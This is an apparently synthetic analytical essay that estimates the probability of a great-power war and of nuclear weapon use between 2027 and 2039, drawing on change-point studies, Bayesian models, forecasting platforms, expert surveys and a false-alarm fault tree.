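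Most scholars of international relations think that nuclear weapons greatly reduce the chance of war between two countries that both have them. They don't seem to prevent crises and smaller clashes, and they didn't stop India and Pakistan from fighting a small war in 1999. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and both sides sent up fighters, the American ones carrying nuclear weapons. The spy plane's pilot turned back before any fighting began.

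Incidents like this one may show that deterrence worked, since leaders on both sides had every reason to back down, or that the world was lucky. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) lean toward the second view. They argue that the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War by managing a continuously high risk, sometimes only barely. They credit direct communication, hours in which to decide, and red lines that both sides understood, and they expect military AI to shorten the time for decisions. They give no probability of great-power war, so their argument can't be turned into a hazard rate, but it weakens the assumption that whatever kept the peace before 1990 will keep working between different rivals.

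### What change-point tests can and cannot detect

Statisticians have tried to settle the dispute with change-point tests, which search a series for dates when its behavior shifted. A program lists the wars by date, tries cutting the list in different places, and measures how well a separate distribution fits each segment. More cuts always improve the fit, so the program applies a penalty for each one and keeps only those that improve the fit by more than the penalty.

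*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found shifts in battle deaths in the 1830s, around 1910, around 1950 and in 1994. The published version, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (2020), gives the same periods in vaguer terms, such as the "early to mid-20th century". *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess for the break, though it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. He said the number of deaths before and after the break clearly differed.

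Both teams studied how deadly wars were, not how often they began. Fagan and colleagues used the starting dates only to put the wars in order. A finding that wars became smaller after 1950 therefore doesn't rule out that great powers are as likely as ever to start one. The finding is still relevant because a war with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths doesn't count, and nuclear-armed states may be stopping their clashes early.

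Heavy tails also make these tests imprecise. Fagan and colleagues tested the available methods on 600 simulated wars with a single change in the middle. Most combinations of settings failed to detect exactly one change. Even with one of the best combinations, only about a fifth of the reported changes fell within eight wars of the true one, or roughly three years of history. Fagan and colleagues then chose a more flexible method for the real data.

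Failure to find a change in the pattern of wars is also weak evidence that none occurred. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* notes that Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted power laws to the wars before and after the Second World War, could not reject equal slopes, and took this as a sign of continuity. With so few large wars, they would probably have got the same result even if the slope had changed moderately. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, also found no evidence of a decline when he used raw death tolls. Dividing deaths by world population would make a decline more likely to appear, because the population has grown so much, but Clauset objects that wars do not grow in proportion to population.

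Tests on all wars can hardly detect a change in great-power wars. If about 50 wars begin in a century and two are between great powers, abolishing great-power war would remove 4 percent of the total. Braumoeller found that pairs of countries exchanged fire more often during the Cold War than in any other period since 1800 except the world wars. That could be true even if the superpowers had become almost certain not to fight each other.

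The 1994 shift toward peace also looks less convincing now. The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) reported that the world had become more peaceful over the previous 30 years. By 2024, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most since the series began in 1946. Most of these were civil wars and conflicts between smaller powers, so they add little to the count of great-power wars, but they are evidence against a general decline in conflict.

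### Giving each hypothesis a weight

Since the record isn't enough to decide between the two hypotheses, it makes sense to use both. Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours overview, did this in 2022. He gave a prior of 65 percent to constant risk, with a 2 percent chance of war each year, and a prior of 35 percent to durable peace, with a yearly chance 80 percent lower, or 0.4 percent. He then used Bayes' rule to update these weights on the 77 years since 1945, which he counted as free of great-power war.

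| Step | Constant risk | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 65% | 35% |
| Yearly chance of war | 2% | 0.4% |
| Chance of 77 quiet years | 21.1% | 73.4% |
| Prior weight × that chance | 0.137 | 0.257 |
| New weight (share of the sum, 0.394) | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of war in the next 77 years | 78.9% | 26.6% |
| Chance of war in 13 years | 23.1% | 5.1% |

The quiet years happen to reverse the weights almost exactly. For the period to 2100, the forecast is 0.35 × 78.9 + 0.65 × 26.6, or 45 percent. For 13 years, it is 0.35 × 23.1 + 0.65 × 5.1, or 11 percent. Adding the years through 2026, assuming the rest of the year stays quiet, changes the result by less than half a percentage point.

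Applying the constant-hazard formula to Clare's 45 percent would give only 9.6 percent before 2040. That figure is too low because the model is a mixture, and the average hazard in a mixture falls over time. If the world gets to 2060 without a great-power war, constant risk will look less plausible than it does now, so more of the model's risk falls in the early years.

The priors are the weakest part of the calculation. Clare tried to imagine what he would have believed if he had known about nuclear weapons, trade and everything else since 1945 except that the peace had lasted, and he admits that this is hard. With 81 years of peace, a prior of 80 percent on constant risk gives a 14 percent chance of war before 2040, and a prior of 40 percent gives 8 percent. The annual risk of 0.4 percent under durable peace is also an assumption. Raising it to 1 percent increases the chance of war before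 2040 to 17 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent reduces the chance to 7 percent.

### Whether Korea counts

Clare names the Korean War as the last war in which great powers fought each other, yet he calculates as if there had been none since 1945. Counting Korea would make a large difference, because one war in 81 years is about what would be expected if the risk had stayed constant.

Under constant risk, the chance of exactly one year with a new war in 81 is 81 × 0.02 × 0.98^80, or 32 percent. Under durable peace, it is 81 × 0.004 × 0.996^80, or 24 percent. Counting one such year therefore raises the weight on constant risk from 65 to 72 percent, and the chance of a great-power war before 2040 becomes 18 percent.

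A count that includes Korea should also include the smaller wars of the nineteenth century. Otherwise it applies a stricter standard before 1945 than after. The next table repeats the calculation with the higher rate of 4.6 percent a year for constant risk. In both rows, the durable-peace rate is a fifth of the constant-risk rate.

| Yearly rate before 1945 | Korea left out | Korea counted |
|---|---|---|
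| 2% | 11% | 18% |
| 4.6% | 14% | 22% |

More than doubling the historical rate of great-power war raises the estimated chance of one before 2040 by only three or four percentage points. If such wars were more frequent in the past, their absence since then is more surprising, which more strongly suggests that peace will last. The treatment of the Korean War affects the estimate about twice as much.

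There are decent arguments for not counting the Korean War as a great-power war. China in 1950 had just emerged from a civil war, and its place among the strongest states was debatable. It also had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so the war isn't evidence against the claim that two nuclear powers avoid fighting each other. The United States, China, Russia and India all have nuclear weapons today. The argument for counting it is that American and Chinese forces killed a great many of each other's soldiers while their leaders kept the war inside a third country, and a war over Taiwan could begin in much the same way.

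Starting the record in 1954 would avoid the problem and give 12 percent at the lower historical rate. But choosing a start date just after a war, knowing that no other followed, makes the peace since then seem like stronger evidence of low risk than it is.

### What the published forecasts count as a war

Published forecasts differ in what they count, and the differences are large enough to explain some of the gaps between them.

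Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22 percent on 6 September 2026, with about 3,300 forecasters. To count, a war must involve countries with more than 30 percent of world output or more than half the world's population, and must kill more than 10 million people, a far stricter threshold than 1,000 battle deaths. The forecast converts to 13 percent before 2040. The 2050 forecast was 25 percent in June and 20 percent in March 2023, so changes of opinion alone move the converted figure between about 10 and 15 percent.

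In the later 80,000 Hours overview, Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and he considers anything from 10 to 50 percent reasonable. His mixture model implied only 22 percent, but he raised the estimate after considering forecasts and current relations between the great powers. Measured from mid-2023, one in three becomes 18 percent before 2040, and the range becomes 5 to 29 percent.

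Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, was less worried. Five of its members gave a 23.5 percent chance of direct great-power conflict this century, which is about 4 percent before 2040 if the risk is constant. They gave a higher chance, 25 percent, to a war at least as bad as the Second World War. They were unsure whether the second question covered wars between other states, but a war that large without great powers is hard to picture, so the mismatch shows that these estimates are rough.

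Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked Metaculus forecasters when two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets would next be at war. The community's median forecast was July 2035. The question resolved on 21 April 2024, although no new war had broken out between major powers.

The probable reason is that Ukraine had joined the ten biggest military spenders, which meant that two of the ten were at war with each other. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes the usual ranking, placed Russia third for 2023 in *Global military spending surges amid war, rising tensions and insecurity* (2024). *Military spending worldwide rises to record $2,443 billion*, a report on the same data by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, put Ukraine eighth, after a 51 percent increase in its spending. This is an inference, because Metaculus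 gives no explanation on the page and SIPRI's release is dated 22 April, a day after the resolution. A linked question, ForkLeaf's *Will the next "Great Power" war be a nuclear war?*, was annulled, which would make sense if the first had resolved on a technicality.

A successor forecasting question defines great powers by output, population or permanent membership of the UN Security Council. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of a great-power war by July 2035, and their median date for one was April 2045. Interpolating between those dates gives about a 36 percent chance of war before 2040. Only 19 people had made a forecast, and the population criterion could include countries that few would call great powers.

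| Forecast | What has to happen | Published chance | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Direct great-power conflict | 23.5% by 2100 | 4% |
| Metaculus, "World War Three" | Over 10 million deaths, countries with a large share of world output or population | 22% before 2050 | 13% |
| Clare, mixture model | Great-power war | 45% by 2100 | 11% |
| Clare, later judgment | Great-power war | About 33% before 2050 | 18% |
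| Metaculus, successor question | War between powers defined by output, population or Security Council seat | 50% by April 2045 | 36% |

The 13 percent for a world war and the 4 percent for any great-power conflict can't both be right, since almost any world war would also be a great-power conflict. If the Metaculus forecasters are right about a world war, the chance of a great-power war with at least 1,000 battle deaths must be well above 13 percent. That would support the table's two highest figures, 18 and 36 percent, but a crowd's forecast of such a distant and unlikely event is weak evidence, and Samotsvety's smaller group considered the same factors and gave a much lower estimate.

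The published forecasts somewhat overstate the chance of a war that could interrupt AI development, because they also count wars set off by the arrival of very advanced AI. Metaculus lists the possibility that such AI may come soon among its reasons for expecting a world war, but a war that breaks out because the AI has already arrived can't postpone its arrival.

### Taiwan and the other likely flashpoints

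In June 2023, 80,000 Hours collected forecasts of war between particular pairs of countries. The forecasts gave a 17 percent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 19 percent for China and India before 2035, and 20 percent for a war between the United States and Russia with at least 1,000 battle deaths before 2050. Scaled to 13 years, these chances are 19, 21 and 10 percent. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one war would be 43 percent, more than twice Clare's overall estimate on the same page.

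The pair questions may have set a lower bar for war, or the forecasters may have given each scenario too much weight because the question named it. In either case, adding up such forecasts is a bad way to estimate the total probability.

The June 2023 forecast for fighting between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths was 68 percent by 2050, which converts to 43 percent before 2040. This would be a great-power war only if the United States joined. The Taiwan figure converts to 39 percent before 2035, compared with 17 percent for a war between the United States and China. Even if every US-China war began over Taiwan, these forecasts would imply roughly a 44 percent chance that a deadly clash there would draw in the United States. A blockade that killed fewer than 100 people would not count toward the Taiwan forecast, but it could still interrupt the supply of chips.

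More recent forecasts cover shorter periods. In November 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 2.5 percent chance of active warfare between the United States and China before 2027. That is around 2 percent a year, slightly more than the 2023 forecast implied. The difference means little, because people find it hard to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance.

Hardly anything can be learned from the forecasts that have come due. Havlickova's *Will China get involved in the Russo-Ukrainian conflict by 2024?* (2022) closed at 1 percent and resolved as no, but a no would also have been likely if the right figure had been 10 percent. The "Great Power" question resolved as yes, but probably because of a budget ranking.

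Surveys of experts are more alarming. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, conducted in November and December 2025. Seventy percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65 percent a year earlier and 50 percent the year before that. More than 40 percent expected a world war among great powers in the same period, and 43 percent of that group thought it would start around Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

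These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 447 respondents thought a world war had a 45 percent chance, the share expecting one would be zero, and if they all thought it had a 55 percent chance, the share would be 100 percent. The trend is more useful than the level. Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) also found that 40 percent expected a world war, so worry about Taiwan has grown while worry about a world war has barely changed. Perhaps more of these experts now expect an attack that the United States stays out of, or that remains limited.

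In its conflict survey for 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts how likely each of 30 scenarios was to occur that year. They gave at least an even chance to 28 of them, including a crisis between China and Taiwan, which makes that rating hard to interpret. Such a crisis could also end without fighting.

### A low, a central and a high figure

Reasonable figures for the chance of a great-power war with at least 1,000 battle deaths from 2027 to 2039 are 5, 15 and 23 percent.

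The low figure, 0.4 percent a year, comes from the durable-peace hypothesis alone. Samotsvety's forecast is close to it. This figure or a lower one fits the view that nuclear weapons have ended major war between the countries that have them, except by accident.

The central estimate of 15 percent is based on the mixture model with the higher historical rate, which fits a threshold of 1,000 deaths better than a rate of two wars a century does. That model gives 14 percent without the Korean War and 22 percent with it. The estimate is closer to the lower result because both sides in any likely great-power war would now have nuclear weapons, which was not true in 1950. The "World War Three" forecast would support a somewhat higher estimate, and Samotsvety's forecast a much lower one.

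The high figure assumes that the five-century average continues unchanged, and counting Korea together with the smaller wars gives almost the same result. A higher figure would require a specific reason to think the next 13 years are more dangerous than the average since 1500. A reader who is confident that China will attack Taiwan and that the United States will fight has such a reason, and can multiply the two chances. A 43 percent chance of a deadly clash and a 44 percent chance of American involvement give a 19 percent chance of war by this route alone.

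## Use of a nuclear weapon before 2040

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If no country uses one in the rest of 2026, that makes 81 years without nuclear use. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (81 + 1)/(81 + 13 + 1), or 86 percent, that 13 more years will pass without it, which leaves a 14 percent chance of use before 2040. Using the Jeffreys prior instead, with the same record, lowers the chance of use to 1 − (81/94)^(1/2), or 7 percent.

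The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the risk were 1 percent every year, the world would still have a 44 percent chance of going 81 years without nuclear use. By the rule of three, only rates above about 3.7 percent a year are hard to believe, and a 3.7 percent rate would mean a 38 percent chance of nuclear use before 2040.

Either formula also gives the same chance for the use of one nuclear weapon as for the use of a thousand, because no country has used any in war since 1945. But a nuclear catastrophe, with at least 10 million deaths, has to be less likely than nuclear use, because it can't happen without nuclear use. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe therefore requires evidence beyond this record.

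### Whether 1945 counts

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, disagreed about which past uses of nuclear weapons to count when making their estimates. Most started from a count of zero, because the 1945 bombings fell far short of the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Others counted hostile uses of any size and got one or two. A few counted only uses outside a world war and also got zero. One team noted that these choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

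| Record | Events | Jeffreys prior | Laplace in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 years since 1945 | 0 | 7% | 14% |
| 35 years since the end of the Cold War | 0 | 15% | 27% |
| 82 years, the 1945 bombings as one event | 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 82 years, Hiroshima and Nagasaki separately | 2 | 31% | 36% |

Sevilla and Erdil's advice to drop an event that opens the record doesn't strictly apply here, because the record could start with the first nuclear test in July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima. That starting date doesn't depend on whether anyone later used the bomb.

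A better reason to leave 1945 out is that the situation can't recur. Only the United States had nuclear weapons, so nobody could retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that Japan did not know the weapon existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender by threatening to use it. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the weapons' effects are widely known.

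The second row of the table uses only the years since the Cold War, for readers who think earlier years don't resemble the present. Its estimate is higher because 35 years without nuclear use are weaker evidence of safety than 81, not because the later period was more dangerous.

### Near misses

The world came close to nuclear war several times in those 81 years. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American forces spent 30 days on raised nuclear alert. In 1983 reflected sunlight caused Soviet satellites to report American missile launches, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from a submarine.

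Simply counting near misses adds almost nothing to the risk estimated from 81 years without nuclear use. Suppose there have been N near misses, each with the same unknown chance of ending in nuclear use. None did, so Laplace's rule puts that chance at 1/(N + 2). Two near misses in 81 years then give a yearly risk of 2/81 × 1/4, or 0.6 percent, which is 8 percent before 2040. In 2018 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute announced a list of 60 incidents that may have threatened nuclear war, from the Second World War to that year's false missile alert in Hawaii. Sixty near misses give 60/81 × 1/62, or 1.2 percent a year and 14 percent before 2040. Going from two near misses to 60 doesn't quite double the estimate, because each added incident suggests that danger arises more often but is less likely to end in nuclear use.

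Particular incidents provide evidence that the count of zero doesn't include, because a historian can judge how many safeguards were left in each. If a historian concludes that the Cuban crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear use, and that the alarms of 1983 and 1995 each had a 5 percent chance, the expected number of uses since 1945 is 0.43. That is a 0.5 percent chance a year, or 7 percent before 2040. With 10 percent for Cuba and 1 percent for each alarm, the chance before 2040 is 2 percent.

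Such judgments vary widely. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, considered crises, false alarms and conventional wars that might have turned nuclear, and put the expected chance of nuclear war over a 66-year period at more than 50 percent. If the yearly risk is constant, that implies a chance of at least 13 percent over 13 years. XPT participants with high forecasts also tended to give the Cold War's near misses more weight, while some teams warned that any adjustment for them would be very subjective. Governments may be keeping some incidents secret.

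### A fault tree for war by false alarm

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled in detail how a country could wrongly conclude that it is under attack and launch what it believes is a counterattack. The model covers only the United States and Russia, and it excludes deliberate attacks and weapons that explode by accident.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to assess nuclear power plants. The model multiplies the chances of failures that must all occur, and adds the rates of failures when any one of them would be enough.

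The tree is based on the American warning procedure, on the assumption that Russia's is similar. When one sensor detects a possible launch, officers hold a first-level conference to check it. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the launch, such as radar after a satellite detection, they hold a second-level conference. If the attack still looks real, they brief the president, who has to decide whether to fire before the incoming missiles could land. In a crisis, a first-level alarm that nobody can explain in time counts as a second-level one.

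| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level false alarms | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Second-level false alarms | None or two a year | The same records |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Cuba as the one clear case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba |
| Time for leaders to decide | About half an hour to almost none | Where the missiles seem to come from |
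| Chance that leaders launch | Any value, with high ones less likely | No launch so far |

A rough hand calculation for calm periods shows how the inputs combine. Suppose each country has two second-level alarms a year, or 74 over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If none had reached the top level, the rule for events that have never happened would give the next alarm a 1/76 chance of reaching it. Barrett and colleagues know of one alarm, the Norwegian rocket, that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. He didn't launch, so the same rule gives an average launch chance of 1/3. With four second-level alarms a year between the two countries, the yearly risk is 4 × 1/76 × 1/3, or about 1.8 percent.

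The full model also includes crises, nuclear terrorism that looks like a missile attack, and years without second-level alarms. Barrett and colleagues ran it 10,000 times, drawing new input values each time. The mean yearly chance of inadvertent war was 2 percent. The median was 0.9 percent a year, or 11 percent over 13 years. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 0.02 to 7 percent a year, or 0.3 to 61 percent over 13 years.

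This range is wide mainly because the model multiplies several chances that nobody has been able to measure. The clearest example is the chance that a leader would launch after an alarm, since one alarm without a launch is consistent with a leader who would almost never fire and with one who would fire half the time. Nobody knows whether leaders would believe an alarm when relations are calm, either. If they never would, the median falls to 0.3 percent a year, or 4 percent over 13 years. With the values in the table, crises average about 14 hours a year but account for roughly half of the risk in the main version.

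Better data on false alarms would help less than one might expect. In the hand calculation, halving the number of alarms leaves the yearly risk at about 1.7 percent, because fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that officers catch them. Barrett and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in the full model. The list of near misses has the same problem.

The upper end of the range now looks too high. At 7 percent a year, the chance of no such war from 1975 to 2026 would have been about 2.5 percent. At the mean of 2 percent, it would have been 36 percent, so the absence of such a war is only weak evidence against the middle of the range. Barrett and colleagues think their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism are probably too high, but they warn that the model omits many possible failures.

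Barrett's later RAND study, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, describes one such omission, a conventional war in which attacks on radars or command posts make Russia fear that it will lose its nuclear forces. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios, six of them deliberate, but does not estimate a total probability. A fault tree is useful for finding which safeguards matter, but this one can't show whether the chance before 2040 is 1 percent or 20 percent.

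### The 2024 survey of experts and superforecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on this question. It was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. In spring 2024, 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

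The median expert gave 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent for the roughly 20.6 years from the survey to 2045. The experts' figure equals 0.25 percent a year, or 3 percent before 2040. The superforecasters' figure equals 0.6 percent before 2040.

The spread among the experts' forecasts was wider than the gap between the two groups' medians. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from 1 to 18.5 percent, compared with 0.15 to 2.3 percent for the superforecasters. The experts' mean must have been above 6 percent, because a quarter of them gave at least 18.5 percent, another quarter at least 5 percent, and another at least 1 percent.

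People with high forecasts cited tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts cited the decades without nuclear use and leaders' fear of retaliation. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities.

Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between the experts and the superforecasters in their faith in deterrence or in whether they thought a first strike would escalate. Neither belief significantly predicted how high a person's forecast was. Two other possible explanations for the gap between the groups' forecasts have not been tested. The superforecasters may have stayed closer to a very low base rate. People who think nuclear war is likely may also be more inclined to make a career of preventing it, which would raise the experts'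 median whatever the true risk.

One result counts somewhat against the highest forecasts. Williams and colleagues also asked everyone to guess the experts' median forecast. The third of experts who guessed worst had a median forecast of 25 percent, while the best third had 2 percent and the middle third 0.5 percent. People who are better at guessing a group's opinion have also been more accurate on some political questions, but there is little evidence that this holds for forecasts over twenty years. The result may mean only that people with extreme views overestimate how many others share them.

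### The routes they thought likeliest

Both groups thought Russia and NATO were the most likely source of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly, giving substantial shares to the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, China and the United States, and Israel and Iran. Participants also estimated the chance of various events before 2030 and said how much each event would change their forecast of catastrophe.

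| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, not a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Inadvertent detonation | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| US–Russian fighting with over 500 deaths in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
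| India–Pakistan fighting with over 500 deaths in a year | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

Taiwan stands out because an invasion seemed both fairly likely and dangerous. Multiplying the experts' median forecasts gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe by 2045 after an invasion, and about 20 percent after a deliberate detonation. Most of the experts evidently thought a country could use a nuclear weapon without starting a war that kills 10 million people.

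Adding the first two rows gives an estimate for any use of 2.3 percent before 2030 for the experts and 0.6 percent for the superforecasters, which become 5 and 1.4 percent before 2040. These estimates don't fit well with the other answers. If experts put the chance of use at 5 percent and the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent, more than half of all uses would have to end in catastrophe. Medians from separate questions don't have to agree, but a gap this large shows that the numbers are rough.

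A first use might also be very limited. Participants in three Carnegie Endowment workshops on possible conflicts in 2029 generally agreed that an adversary of the United States would most likely cross the nuclear threshold with a test or a demonstration, such as a detonation over open sea. A test doesn't count as nuclear use here, and a demonstration is a borderline case.

### The tournament's nuclear forecasts

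The XPT's nuclear question used the tournament's much higher threshold for a catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The median superforecaster gave 0.5 percent by 2030, 1.8 percent by 2050 and 4 percent by 2100. Experts on nuclear weapons gave 1, 3.4 and 8 percent. The 2030 and 2050 forecasts convert to 0.8 percent before 2040 for the superforecasters and 1.6 percent for the experts.

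The superforecasters' answers in the two studies conflict. Those in the XPT gave 0.8 percent for 800 million deaths, and those in the 2024 survey gave 0.6 percent for 10 million, although reaching 10 million deaths must be at least as likely as reaching 800 million. The groups had different members, and the XPT group answered in 2022, an alarming year. The difference between the two estimates is therefore smaller than the error in either.

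XPT participants also disagreed about *nuclear winter*, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, treats both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain. Uncertainty about nuclear winter matters less at a threshold of 10 million deaths, because attacks on a few large cities could kill that many people directly.

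The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people at 1.5 percent by the end of 2024 and 4 percent by the end of 2030. Only four nuclear experts answered, and they gave 2 and 4.5 percent. No such attack happened by the end of 2024, so only the risk after that date matters here. Extending it gives about 5 percent before 2040 for both groups.

### Crowd forecasts that conflict

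In November 2025, 501 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would be detonated as an act of war by 2050 (tetraspace, 2020, *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war*). On a second Metaculus question, 176 forecasters gave a 75 percent chance of no non-test detonation before 2035, and therefore a 25 percent chance of at least one (randallburns, 2019, *Will no non-test nuclear weapons be detonated before 2035?*). If the annual risk is constant, the first forecast implies a 14 percent chance before 2040 and the second about 34 percent.

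The second question is broader, because an accidental explosion would also count. But accidents would have to be about as likely as nuclear war to explain the gap, and the experts in the 2024 survey gave an accidental detonation only a 1 percent chance by 2030. The gap more likely arose because different people answered the two questions and few of them checked one against the other.

A third question, Metaculus' *How many nuclear weapons will be detonated offensively by 2050?* (2021), implies a 54 percent chance of at least one, since the crowd in August 2025 put 46 percent on fewer than one. That is more than double the 25 percent for almost the same event, and it converts to 34 percent before 2040. The question's format may partly explain the gap. Forecasters had to spread their probability along a scale of numbers, and someone who thought the answer was probably none could easily have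 put too much probability above one.

The first question is the best of the three because it covers the right event and has the most forecasters. Its forecast has changed over time. In December 2024 it was 20 percent, with the middle half of forecasts between 11 and 39 percent. That 20 percent converts to 11 percent before 2040.

### What happened to the alarmed forecasts over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 prompted many short-term forecasts. Metaculus (2022) recruited 13 of its most accurate forecasters and published their median forecasts as of 24 March. For the rest of that year, they gave an 11 percent chance of a Russian nuclear detonation of any kind, mostly because they thought a test or show of force was possible. They gave a 2 percent chance of a detonation that killed someone outside Russia, at most 1 percent of a detonation in Ukraine, and 0.35 percent of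 a full-scale exchange between Russia and the United States. They considered a false alarm or accident the most likely cause of a full-scale war.

None of these events happened. Metaculus annulled its 2021 question *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* on 1 January 2024 because the condition had not been met.

This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 2 percent chance of nuclear use in a year while the other gives 10 percent. After a year without nuclear use, we should put 52 percent of our trust in the first and 48 percent in the second. The lack of an attack is also weak evidence against older forecasts. In a 2005 survey of 79 security specialists, which Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. At that rate, the chance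 of no attack from 2005 to 2026 was about 63 percent.

In the most alarming forecast, American intelligence saw a 50 percent chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson, according to a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that the Carnegie Endowment cites. The forecast can't be scored because Russia withdrew the troops in November 2022, before they were encircled. It may also have helped to prevent nuclear use, since it apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

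Russia's conduct is slightly better evidence than the passing of time. XPT participants mentioned a Russian defeat in Ukraine more often than any other trigger, and Russia gave up Kherson without using a nuclear weapon. But losing one city is much less than losing the war, so this shows only that Russia's threshold for use was higher than some had feared.

Skilled forecasters also disagreed far more than their medians suggest. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

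### The position in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. In the 2024 survey, the median expert who considered a successor treaty thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, but put the chance of one at only 20 percent. The experts therefore already considered a successor unlikely when they estimated the risk at 5 percent, so the expiry alone is a poor reason to raise that estimate. There were also reports in late 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing, but the experts associated new tests by countries other than North Korea with only a small increase in risk.

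Prediction markets are of little help in judging whether the danger has changed since. Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a small play-money market, stood at 5 percent in April 2026 and 2 percent in May. If the same annual chance held for 13 years, the total chance would be 49 percent at the April price and 23 percent at the May price, so a month of trading by a few dozen people would have more than halved the estimate.

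### Separate ranges for use and catastrophe

| Evidence | Event | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 81 years without use, Jeffreys prior | Any use | 7% |
| 81 years without use, Laplace's rule | Any use | 14% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Deliberate or inadvertent detonation | 1.4% |
| Experts, 2024 | Deliberate or inadvertent detonation | 5% |
| XPT, both groups | Weapon that kills over 1,000 people | 5% |
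| Metaculus crowd, question to 2050 | Detonation in war | 14% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 0.6% |
| Experts, 2024 | Over 10 million deaths | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | Over 10 percent of humanity killed | 0.8% |
| XPT nuclear experts | Over 10 percent of humanity killed | 1.6% |

A reasonable central estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon is used from 2027 to 2039 is 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 15 percent. The Jeffreys estimate and the two expert surveys are close to 7 percent. The low end is slightly above the 2024 superforecasters' answer, and the high end is consistent with Laplace's rule and the better of the Metaculus questions. An estimate above 15 percent would require treating 1945 as a guide to the present or relying on the crowd forecasts that conflict with the others.

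The central estimate for a nuclear catastrophe is 2 percent, with a range of 0.6 to 5 percent. The central estimate is about halfway between those of the superforecasters and the experts of 2024, since past scoring gives no reason to prefer either group. It implies that between a quarter and a third of nuclear uses would kill 10 million people. This share is higher than the one in five implied by the experts' answers about a deliberate detonation, because a false alarm could lead straight to a large launch. The high estimate combines a 15 percent chance of use with a one in three chance that use escalates to 10 million deaths. A quarter of the experts gave forecasts that convert to 12 percent or more.

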